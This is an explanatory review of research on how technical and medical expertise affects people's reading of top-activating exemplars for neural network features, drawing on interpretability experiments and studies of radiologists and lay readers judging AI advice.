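# How expertise affects the reading of top-activating exemplars

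## What top-activating exemplars are and what their readers are asked to do

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through layers of simple computing units. For each input, every unit produces a number called its activation. Training, rather than a programmer, determines which inputs make that number large. Researchers who want to know what a unit responds to therefore often search a large dataset for the inputs that activate it most, called its top-activating exemplars, and look for what they have in common.

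The method takes few resources and is easy to explain, and it leaves the last step to human judgement. Somebody has to look at a handful of images (or passages of text, if the network is a language model) and conclude what the feature responds to. This conclusion, or reading, may well differ between a breast radiologist and a software engineer who look at the same nine X-ray patches. Few experiments have directly tested how much the reader's background matters, so part of the answer has to come from neighbouring fields such as radiology and the psychology of judgement.

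### From a dataset to nine images

A feature is what the exemplars are meant to explain. It can be a single unit or a direction in the network's activations (a weighted combination of units), as long as its response to an input is one number. The probe dataset is the collection of inputs that researchers search.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, applied the usual method to Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Their probe dataset was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They ran every image through the network, ranked the images by how strongly each activated a feature, and showed people nine from the top of the ranking. That is about one image in 5,600, so a reader sees only the extreme end of what the feature responds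 to.

In an image network of this type, a unit produces a grid of activations for each picture, one for each position, and the researcher has to reduce the grid to a single number before sorting the pictures. Borowski and colleagues took the average, while Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, took the maximum. The two methods can rank images differently. If the grid has 7 by 7 positions, one image might produce an activation of 20 at a single position and zero at the other 48, while another produces 2 everywhere. The first image ranks higher by the maximum (20 to 2) but lower by the average (0.4 to 2). An X-ray that is dull except for a tiny bright spot behaves like the first image, so the choice of method can decide whether a reader ever sees it.

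Researchers often overlay a heatmap that marks the region of the image responsible for the activation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made theirs directly from the grid. They interpolated it to the size of the image and highlighted every region above a cut-off, set for each unit so that only 0.5% of all positions in the whole dataset exceeded it. The result is coarser than it looks, because on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A highlighted patch can therefore include much of the area around whatever drove the response.

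### What the images leave open

Exemplars show what accompanies a strong activation, which may not be what causes it. If all nine images show beaches, the feature might respond to sand, to the sea or to a horizontal line between two pale areas. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) raises the same concern about explanations that an AI model writes from top-activating images, and proposes intervening on the network instead.

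An older way around the problem is to make an image from scratch. In feature visualization, a researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the feature's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, except for what the method itself adds, which is substantial. Without constraints, the method mostly produces high-frequency noise, so researchers add constraints that make the picture look more natural. The viewer then has to guess which parts come from the network and which from the constraints. A single synthetic image can also show just one aspect of a feature. For one neuron in *Feature Visualization* (2017), the basic synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. A more varied set suggested fur texture, and the real images broadly fit that reading, since they included a spoon whose texture and colour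 resembled dog fur.

Real and synthetic images therefore serve different purposes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat synthetic images as evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. They use real exemplars to test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of input also triggers it. When Borowski and colleagues compared how well the two helped people predict a neuron's response, real images helped more.

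Some neurons do have a second kind of trigger, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known case, also in Inception V1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that cats and cars share; the synthetic images contained whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. They proposed superposition as the explanation, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that one neuron helps represent several concepts.

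If that is right, single neurons are the wrong thing to show people, and this is the reasoning behind the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations, *z*, and rewrites it as a much longer list, *f(z)*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original by multiplying each non-zero entry by a fixed direction of its own and adding up the results:

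reconstruction = *f(z)* × *W* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *W* is one of those directions, and *b* is a constant offset. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active entries, in the hope that each entry will stand for one thing. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) applies the method to a breast-cancer model and turns 2,048 activations into 16,384 features. To find exemplars for a feature, a researcher sorts the probe dataset by that feature's entry in *f(z)*, just as one would sort by a neuron's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, by the measure it uses, such features are markedly more focused on single concepts than the original neurons are.

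But the case against neurons has weakened in the past few months, at least for recent models. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, changed his mind about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he thinks the early evidence for superposition was misread. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree that most neurons have a single dominant role but find some that are truly polysemantic.

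Tigges and colleagues also point out that the count depends on what one accepts as a single concept, which can vary with the reader's background. The specialists who worked with Wu and colleagues described one unit as responding to calcifications together with distortions of the nearby tissue. Someone who knows breast disease may see these as two signs of one process, while someone who doesn't may see them as unrelated and dismiss the unit as incoherent.

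### Naming, predicting and judging

Studies that show exemplars to people ask them for quite different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The most natural task is to ask readers to name what the exemplars show. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed each participant nine strongly activating images with heatmaps and one synthetic image, then asked for a short description in the participant's own words and a confidence rating. A less demanding task is to judge whether a given name fits. Bau and colleagues showed online raters 15 highlighted images and asked them to answer yes or no to whether a phrase described them. More than one name can fit the same images. For one unit in a scene-recognition network, Bau and colleagues' automatic method gave the label "crosswalk", where a human annotator had written "horizontal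 lines". Both describe the images, but a reader given "horizontal lines" would be more likely to expect the unit to respond to window blinds.

The prediction task tests those expectations. After studying the exemplars, the reader predicts how the feature will respond to held-out inputs. In the forced-choice version, the reader sees two new images and picks the one that activates the feature more, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues instead had people click on the part of a new image where they thought the feature would respond. Prediction has the great advantage that answers can be checked against the network's actual response. But it requires less of readers than it may seem to, because they can answer correctly by noticing that a new image resembles the exemplars, without being able to say how they are alike. Conversely, readers may find a feature easy to name but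 have trouble pointing to it in an image.

In the third task the reader judges whether it is acceptable for the model to use the feature. People who commission an inspection usually want to know this, and the answer can't be found in the network. Wu and colleagues came close to this question in their web survey, which asked specialists whether the images showed a recognizable phenomenon and how it was associated with breast cancer. But a feature can be associated with cancer and still be unacceptable to use. For example, surgeons sometimes have a thin wire placed in the breast to mark a suspicious spot, and the wire shows up on the mammogram. *Evaluation of breast calcifications* has an illustration that includes one. A feature that responded to such wires might well be associated with cancer in a set of hospital images, but it would be useless for screening, where nobody has yet found a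 suspicious spot to mark. The reader also needs to know whether the feature influences the model's output, which exemplars don't show.

AI models now do much of the naming. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) took the five most dissimilar images from each feature's top 20 and had MedGemma, a medical AI model, write a description. A second copy of the model then had to pick out that description from five candidates. Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions written by AI agents let a judge model tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. Neither result shows whether a model should rely on a feature, and the choice of human reader still matters a great deal for judging that.

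### Two kinds of expertise

This literature uses "expert" in two senses. The experts in the study by Borowski and colleagues had technical expertise, which is experience with neural networks or with methods for interpreting them. They were familiar with image networks of the kind tested, and most also knew feature visualization. The experts in the study by Wu and colleagues, two radiologists specialized in breast imaging and a medical physicist, had domain expertise, which is trained knowledge of the subject matter in the images. A lay reader lacks both kinds, or whichever is at issue, so a radiologist who has never worked with a neural network is a lay reader in the technical sense.

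An interpretability researcher and a doctor can bring very different knowledge to the same exemplars. For example, a feature's nine exemplars might all be mammogram patches with small white specks in a line. The researcher could correctly describe them as "white specks in a row". The researcher also knows things about the display that the doctor may not: the heatmap is coarse, the feature may also respond to something else that appears only further down the ranking, and nine images are a tiny and extreme sample.

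A radiologist who sees calcifications, which are deposits of calcium, needs to identify their type. Specks along a line may lie in the wall of an artery. Radiologists class these vascular calcifications as typically benign, and one of the specialists in the survey by Wu and colleagues named a unit "Calcified Vessels". Other specks are fine, rod-like and branching. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026), a review of the standard American vocabulary for breast imaging, reports that about 50–70% of fine linear or branching calcifications turn out to be malignant, against roughly 7–29% for the other suspicious shapes. The name a radiologist chooses can determine what happens to the patient. For calcifications termed "amorphous", meaning indistinct and low-density, *Amorphous breast calcifications* reports a 20% chance of malignancy and a recommendation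 to examine the tissue.

So "white specks in a row" could describe either a feature that a cancer detector should probably have or one that would be worrying if it raised the cancer score. The researcher might still do well at the prediction task, at least if the new images contrast specks with smooth tissue. Only a test that compared diseased ducts with calcified arteries would show that the description doesn't distinguish between them.

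The radiologist can go wrong in the opposite direction, by using a precise clinical term for a distinction that the network may not draw. A feature that responds to any small bright dots could have nine exemplars that all show malignant calcifications, only because the probe dataset contained a lot of them. "Fine linear branching calcification" would then describe the exemplars accurately but be too narrow for the feature. Domain knowledge improves the description of the pictures, but whether it improves the inference from the pictures to the network needs testing.

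### What hangs on it for an audit

An exemplar-based audit examines a model and draws its conclusions from readings of this sort. Such audits can also use text instead of images. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their top-activating passages and used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models. Any auditor has to decide whom to hire, and the choice greatly affects how many readings are practical. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online at $2.95 each and collected some 13,400 usable responses, or about ten cents of participants' pay per response. Wu and colleagues had three specialists, gave them surveys of 40 to 50 units because a full set would have been too much, and reported on 134 units from four networks. Covering the 16,384 features in *Mammo-SAE* once would take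 more than 120 studies of that size.

If lay readers do as well as specialists, an auditor can examine thousands of features. Otherwise, the auditor has to choose a small number for the specialists and justify the choice. Lay readers' performance also determines how much the auditor can conclude from a feature's name. If a careful reader without medical training names a feature "white specks", that is decent evidence that it responds to small bright spots, but a hospital can't yet use the name to learn whether the model confuses a hardened artery with a tumour.

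## Does experience with neural networks make a better reader?

The best evidence that lay readers can stand in for people who know neural networks comes from one laboratory experiment with 23 participants. Borowski and colleagues expected the two groups to differ but found no significant difference. They suggested that future studies could recruit larger groups of lay people, and much of the later work has done so. But the sample was small, and the task was easy enough that experts had little room to do better.

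### Picking one of two photographs

Participants in both of their experiments made a forced choice. In the fullest layout, the right of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a feature, and the left showed the nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking. Participants picked the one they thought would strongly activate the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They had no time limit and learned after each answer whether it was right.

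Experiment I tested ten experts on 45 features of Inception V1. Each participant worked with real exemplars, with synthetic images and with no reference images. They chose correctly 92% of the time with real exemplars, 82% with synthetic images and only slightly more often than chance without reference images. They were also more confident with real exemplars and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the real photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat. The synthetic images activated the features about ten times as strongly as the real ones, so stronger activation evidently doesn't make an image a better explanation.

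Experiment II added lay readers and varied the layout. Participants saw either one strongly activating image or nine, with or without the same number of weakly activating images beside them. With one strongly activating image alone, they were right 73% of the time if it was real and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, those figures rose to 91% and 72%. Showing more images and including weakly activating ones both tended to improve accuracy, more so with real images.

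The weakly activating images help partly because they let people answer by elimination. A few participants in Experiment I said that if one of the two photographs clearly belonged with the weak images, the other had to be the answer. People can do this without knowing much about what the feature responds to, and a 2026 control experiment by Colin and colleagues confirmed that people beat chance even when the supposedly strong images carry almost no information.

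### Ten experts and thirteen lay readers

Participants only had to be familiar with convolutional networks, the type of image network that includes Inception V1, to count as experts. The experimenter gave lay participants a simpler explanation of the task, telling them that a computer program had "favorite images" and asking which of the two photographs would be another favorite. They didn't need to know what an activation is.

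Experts and lay readers did not differ significantly (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44). If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 44% of the time. Experts also did not gain significantly more than lay readers from either kind of image (p = .53). Both groups did better with real exemplars.

Borowski and colleagues also compared experts who knew only the networks, those who had read about feature visualization, and those who had used it. With synthetic images, scores fell as expertise increased in Experiment I but rose in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained a single person, so the opposite trends are probably noise. Computational neuroscientists, who might know similar images from research on animals, scored about the same as machine-learning researchers.

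With the same layout of nine strong and nine weak images, the experts in Experiment I scored 82% on synthetic images, and the mixed group in Experiment II scored 72%. Expertise may not explain this difference, because Experiment II also used different features and gave people fewer trials with each layout. Scores on real images were nearly the same in both experiments, so a general lack of skill among the lay readers seems an unlikely explanation.

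### How large a difference could the experiment have missed?

A non-significant result can mean that two groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. The published error bars make it possible to work out roughly which differences the experiment could have detected. They extend two standard errors to either side of the average, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For nine strong and nine weak real images, the error bar was 3 percentage points with 23 participants, which gives

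standard deviation ≈ (3 ÷ 2) × √23 ≈ 7 points.

The same calculation for synthetic images, with an error bar of 4 points, gives about 10 points. An experiment with groups of 10 and 13 has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (at the usual 5% level) only if the true difference is about 1.24 standard deviations, or roughly 9 points for real images and 12 for synthetic ones.

This slightly understates the experiment's sensitivity, because the reported test seems to have averaged over all the layouts. Each participant gave 160 main answers, and luck evens out over so many. At the accuracies reported, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and differences between people would add to that. The smallest difference the test could reliably detect was therefore probably between 4 and 6 points.

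The experiment is reasonable evidence against a large advantage for experts. An F of 0.6 means the observed gap was smaller than its standard error, so there is no sign of an advantage in the data. A smaller advantage could still matter. If experts were right 95% of the time and lay readers 90%, lay readers would make twice as many mistakes, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that difference.

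Another result from the same paper shows how easily a group this size can hide a small effect. Borowski and colleagues compared features that researchers had picked because they looked interpretable with features picked at random. The difference was not significant for real images (p = .59) or synthetic ones (p = .18) alone, but it was when they analysed both together (p = .035). They concluded that hand-picking may have a small effect, and it seems right to say the same of expertise.

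### An easy test leaves little room for skill

Even a much larger group might not have revealed an advantage with real exemplars. If lay readers are right about 91% of the time, perfect experts can beat them by only 9 points, which is about the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect in that layout. This ceiling can't fully explain the result, because the average with synthetic images was 72%, which left experts room to do better, and there was still no sign that they benefited more.

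The choice of test photographs also made the task easy. The strongly activating photograph came from around the hundredth place in a ranking of 50,000, and the weakly activating one came from the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues chose them deliberately to measure the best performance the images could support. They say on their project page that the task amounts to judging which photograph looks more similar to the strong examples. Most people can do that without knowing anything about neural networks.

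Later work showed that accuracy depends heavily on these extremes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same kind of choice to more than 1,900 online workers, covering 767 units in nine networks. When the photographs came from the very ends of the ranking, workers with real exemplars were right about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, the researchers then used less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, but kept the same exemplars. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the researchers expected the units to behave similarly across this range, which would make it fair to test the less extreme photographs against the same exemplars.

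This harder version would be a much better test of whether technical expertise has an effect. Someone who has studied many features may know that a unit which seems to respond to dogs often responds to a texture, and may be better at guessing what a moderate activation looks like. But nine extreme images may not contain the information needed, in which case nobody could do well. The 2023 experiment recruited only online workers, so we can't tell from it which is right.

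Feedback may also have narrowed the gap between experts and lay participants. Lay participants in particular told Borowski and colleagues that learning the right answer after each trial helped them find new strategies. An expert may start with strategies that a lay reader picks up in the first twenty trials. Readers who name features for an audit get no such feedback, because they have no correct names to check theirs against.

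### Predicting what happens when part of the image is covered

Much the same team ran a harder test a year later. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers could tell which part of an image causes a feature to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activated a feature and made two copies, each with a different place hidden by a square. The square covered 16% of the image and was filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy it was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants studied nine reference images and then chose the copy they thought would activate the feature more.

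Suppose the nine references all show dogs, and the two options are copies of one photograph, one with a square hiding the face and the other with a square hiding the body. Someone who has noticed that only the eyes are alike in all nine references will choose the copy with the face visible, while someone who has concluded "dogs" will be unsure. Because both copies come from the same photograph, matching by overall similarity is less useful than in the first test, and people have to identify something closer to a cause.

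Online workers found the task difficult, answering correctly 60% of the time with no references and about 67% with synthetic ones. They scored 66–67% with real exemplars, with a mixture of real and synthetic images, and with exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible did nearly as well, at 63%, without any references.

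The paper also reports results for "experts", but these were only its two first authors, too few to represent everyone who works with neural networks. They scored 1–6% better than the online workers. They had designed the task, had already labelled the main objects in the same photographs, and saw those photographs again in each condition. Zimmermann and colleagues sensibly present these scores as an upper bound on what people can do.

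Still, lay readers scored only around 67% in this small comparison, so a ceiling could not have hidden an expert advantage, as it could in the larger one. Almost every flaw in the comparison also favoured the experts, who knew the networks, the task and the pictures, yet they gained a few points at most. This suggests that the information in the reference images is the main limit on readers here. If so, an auditor would gain more from better evidence about a feature than from readers with more technical experience.

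An expert and a lay reader with equal scores may still read the images differently, because two people can be right equally often while disagreeing about many of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often pairs of online workers made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The averages were at most about 0.40.

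Before this experiment, the team repeated the original two-photograph task online with 260 people. They chose that sample size to give themselves an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original difference between real and synthetic images. Accuracy was 84% with real exemplars and 65% with synthetic ones, so the main finding also held outside the laboratory. Experts in Experiment I scored higher with real exemplars, at 92%, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of expertise either, because the online version used fewer kinds of features, gave each person only nine main trials, and took place wherever the participants were.

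### Machine-learning experts and everyday photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay users and 11 machine-learning experts on a different task. Participants saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions that had mattered for the label. Others saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which were the training photographs with the predicted label that the network represented most similarly to it.

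Nearest neighbours explain one decision about one photograph, while top-activating exemplars explain a feature. But readers use both in a similar way, comparing a new image with a few examples and deciding whether it belongs. All 11 experts were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and they worked with ImageNet photographs, as half of the lay users did.

| Explanation shown | Lay users: average accuracy | Experts: average accuracy |
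|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% (34 people) | 76.7% (6 people) |
| Heatmap | 72.6% (31 people) | 68.0% (5 people) |

Nguyen and colleagues ran the expert study to see whether neighbours beat heatmaps for experts too, and neighbours did. The study was not designed to compare experts with lay users, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough comparison. If both groups vary equally, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about ±5 points for neighbours and ±8 for heatmaps. So there is no sign that experts make better use of examples. The experts who had heatmaps scored lower than lay users, though with five people this may well be chance. That result still counts against the idea that knowing how an explanation works makes someone much better at using it.

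All of these experiments have a limitation that more participants wouldn't remove. ImageNet consists largely of ordinary photographs of animals and objects, and almost everyone is an expert on those. A lay reader who has never heard of a convolutional network still knows what a dog's ear or a car door looks like. When Nguyen and colleagues asked lay users before each question whether they knew the category, they said yes in about 79% of ImageNet trials, compared with 43% in a parallel experiment on dog breeds.

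Examples were also riskier on the dog breeds. When the network had given an unaltered photograph the wrong breed, users who saw neighbours noticed the mistake 33% of the time, compared with 42% for users who saw only the label and the confidence score. The neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which made the wrong label look plausible. Users did no better on breeds they said they knew, but knowing a breed's name doesn't mean they could tell it from its closest relative. The expert group never saw this set, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of dogs anyway.

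An audit of a medical network would be more like the dog breeds than like ImageNet, so the null result on technical expertise applies only to readers who already understand what is in the pictures. It is some evidence that a radiologist doesn't need a background in machine learning to take part, but not that a lay reader can replace the radiologist.

### What has changed since 2021

The advantage of real exemplars over synthetic images has held up best. It appeared in all nine networks in the 2023 study, including one trained in a way that researchers had expected to produce clearer synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) tested a newer method for making such images by repeating the covered-image task with 191 online participants. These studies all compared kinds of explanation and no longer included participants'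 technical background in the design.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers rated whether features were interpretable, answering yes, maybe or no. They then had 16 students with no specialist knowledge of interpretability repeat the ratings, to reduce the bias that authors might bring to their own work. Technical experience may be a liability here, because a researcher who has spent months on a method may see a pattern where an outsider sees nine unrelated pictures. Unlike a prediction, a rating has no correct answer that would expose this.

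AI models can now make the two-image choice in place of a human reader. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two images activates a feature more, for 5,000 pairs in each combination of dataset and network. The model saw the top exemplars either alone or with the lowest-activating images, much as Borowski's participants did. An auditor who needs only these predictions may soon have little use for human readers, expert or not.

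Technical experience could still help with judgements that a forced-choice task doesn't measure. A researcher who keeps in mind the limits of heatmaps and extreme examples may name a feature more carefully, but gets the same mark in the two-photograph task as someone who just picks the more similar picture.

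## Does knowledge of the subject matter make a better reader?

People read examples much worse when they don't know the subject. In the clearest experiment, the same readers caught 77% of a classifier's errors in a script they knew and 43% in one they didn't. The evidence on trained specialists is weaker and more mixed. Radiologists are better than other physicians at telling good advice from bad, but examples can mislead them too.

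All of this evidence comes from studies that use examples to explain a model's decisions rather than its internal features. A typical participant sees an X-ray, the model's diagnosis and a few similar X-rays with the same diagnosis, then decides whether the model is right. Readers of feature exemplars also compare pictures, so that part of the task is the same, as it was for the nearest neighbours in the previous section.

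A radiologist can often tell whether a diagnosis is right without looking at the examples. The correct answer about a feature, however, is how strongly the network responds, and a radiologist doesn't learn that in medical training. Studies of decisions may therefore overstate how much a specialist would gain when reading features.

### The same readers, two scripts

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, recruited 96 native English speakers online and showed them handwritten numerals that a network had labelled. Half were Arabic numerals, which English speakers learn as children, and half were in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each numeral appeared with the network's label and three nearest neighbours from the training images. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct and how helpful the neighbours were.

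Before each half, participants saw a typical image of every numeral with its name, so they knew roughly what a Kannada 4 should look like, but not how far a handwritten 4 can stray from that before it becomes a different numeral. Each person judged 21 numerals per script, of which the network had labelled 12 correctly and 9 wrongly.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that readers accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
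| Wrong labels that readers rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, correct labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The published counts suggest that these percentages leave out neutral ratings of 3. If so, people judging Kannada numerals accepted wrong labels more often than they rejected them. They were worse at telling wrong labels from correct ones, not just more inclined to agree with the network, because they also rejected more of its correct labels (10%, against less than 1% for Arabic numerals).

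The lay readers also seem not to have noticed how badly they were doing. They rated the neighbours as fairly helpful even when the label was wrong, spent no longer on those items than on items in the familiar script, and reported about the same trust in both systems. If an auditor asks lay readers whether the exemplars helped, people who misread them could still say yes.

Every participant saw neighbours on every item, so the experiment shows that familiarity matters when people read examples, but it can't show whether the examples help. An earlier experiment from the same group, which Ford and Keane describe, used Arabic numerals and included people who saw no neighbours. Those who saw neighbours judged the network's errors less harshly. With the dog breeds in the previous section, neighbours similarly made a wrong label look plausible.

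Testing the same people on both scripts rules out differences in care, intelligence or screen size as explanations for the result. But it also means that Ford and Keane tested no trained specialists. They compared a skill that nearly everyone practises daily with no skill at all, which is a wider gap than the one between a radiologist and an emergency doctor. They also tested no one who grew up reading Kannada. Such a group would have settled whether Kannada numerals are harder for anyone to tell apart, which might still be true even though the two sets of images were matched for visual similarity.

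### Can better examples make up for missing knowledge?

The same researchers later tried to help lay readers by changing the examples. Nearest neighbours can hide a network's mistakes. If the network classifies a badly written 4 as a 5, the training images of 5 that most resemble it are likely to be unusual, and a reader would spot the mistake more easily by comparing the 4 with a typical 5.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, built a typical image of each numeral from the median value of each pixel across its training images. They identified the regions that mattered most to the network for that numeral, then picked the three training images closest to the typical one in those regions. These images were less similar to the numeral in question than ordinary neighbours were, but more typical of the label.

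They tested 98 people on Kannada numerals, showing half of them ordinary neighbours and the other half the new examples. The network had mislabelled half of the 36 items. People who saw the new examples judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% for the others, and took about three seconds less per item. They were more doubtful about wrong labels (2.49 against 2.83 on the five-point scale) and equally confident about correct ones. But they did not find the examples more helpful or trust the system more.

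So an auditor can make up for some missing knowledge by choosing better examples, but probably not much. The gain was 5 points, whereas the gap between the two scripts in the 2022 experiment was roughly 20 points over all items. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the second experiment included more errors and its percentages seem to count neutral answers. Kannada numerals are also clean, centred and simple, while a median image of thousands of mammograms would be a grey blur.

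### Radiologists and other physicians

An experiment with physicians comes closer to the choice an auditor faces. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University. They recruited 220 physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from what they believed was an AI system as good as an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

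The physicians saw one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease from another patient, with a note that the system had found the two images similar.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

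The advantage of the box was statistically significant when the advice was right, but the small difference in the other direction when the advice was wrong was not. Physicians given a comparison image have to work out what the two X-rays have in common, which is sometimes hard. For one patient with a broken rib, 64% of physicians shown a box agreed with the correct advice, compared with 46% of those shown another patient's X-ray. A fracture can be tiny, and seeing one in another patient's chest doesn't show the physician where to look in this one. Readers of feature exemplars without heatmaps face the same problem.

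Specialist training gave limited protection against wrong advice. Across both explanations, physicians with wrong advice gave the correct diagnosis about 25% of the time. Radiologists made up 60% of the participants, so they would have been right only about 42% of the time even if the other physicians had got all of these cases wrong. Some of these errors would have happened without the advice. Physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice but didn't commit to a diagnosis then, so there is no record of how many changed their minds.

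Radiologists did judge the quality of the advice better. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with only 0.39 points for the other physicians. This is probably the experiment's best evidence that domain expertise helps people judge what a model presents. But the ratings were for the advice as a whole, and the difference between the groups would have appeared even if radiologists had ignored the examples and relied on their own diagnosis.

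When the advice was right, the box helped radiologists more than the typical X-ray only when the system reported low confidence, whereas it helped the others more only when the system reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that radiologists were sceptical of low-confidence comparisons, while the others were easily swayed by a box shown with high confidence. But the low-confidence comparison images also showed subtler signs of disease, so radiologists may have reacted to the images rather than the reported confidence. The statistical evidence for this pattern is also weak (p = .04 after correction for multiple tests).

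The researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. Both radiologists and non-radiologists agreed faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing the typical X-ray slowed them down, but there was no sign that this helped them catch significantly more errors.

### Lay people, medical students and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger project that included 623 people with no medical background. They had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs, each shown with a model's answer. The model was right on ten. One group also saw three similar photographs with the label the model had chosen. Other groups saw a heatmap, a written explanation from a language model, or just the model's answer and its confidence.

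With similar photographs, lay people's accuracy rose by 10.9 points when the model was right and fell by 17.0 points when it was wrong. With only the model's answer and confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Lay people who saw similar photographs still followed the model whether it was right or wrong, at least as much as those who saw no examples, so the photographs didn't make them good judges of the model.

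Doctors seemed to do much better. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe presents this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

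That reading is too generous, because the physicians' first diagnosis without help was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could hardly lower a score that low, since replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change it. Lay people started at about 70% on their own task, so their scores had much more room to fall.

Medical students provide a fairer comparison, since 320 of them did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues counted how many people in each group answered correctly only when the model was right. After adjustment for other differences, this pattern was about 7 percentage points more common among students (p = .037). It was also less common among people with more experience of skin disease. So expertise probably makes people somewhat less dependent on a model, but this result combines all four kinds of explanation and doesn't isolate the effect of examples.

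Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's answer against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. If this is right, clinicians may lose much of that advantage when they read feature exemplars. A radiologist who looks at nine mammogram patches has no prior opinion about what unit 437 responds to and has to form one from the pictures, just as a lay reader does.

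### Radiology trainees who had to predict the model

Reading a feature means predicting what a network will do, which is different from diagnosing a patient. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tested such predictions directly, though with only seven radiology residents and one medical student. The network detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Participants first diagnosed an X-ray themselves. They then studied four other X-rays with the network's answers and predicted its answer for the first.

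The four examples always included one of each possible outcome: pneumothorax that the network had found, pneumothorax it had missed, a healthy lung it had recognised and a false alarm. Folke and colleagues chose them by a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson:

*P*(examples | answer) ∝ *P*(learner reaches the answer | examples) × *P*(examples)

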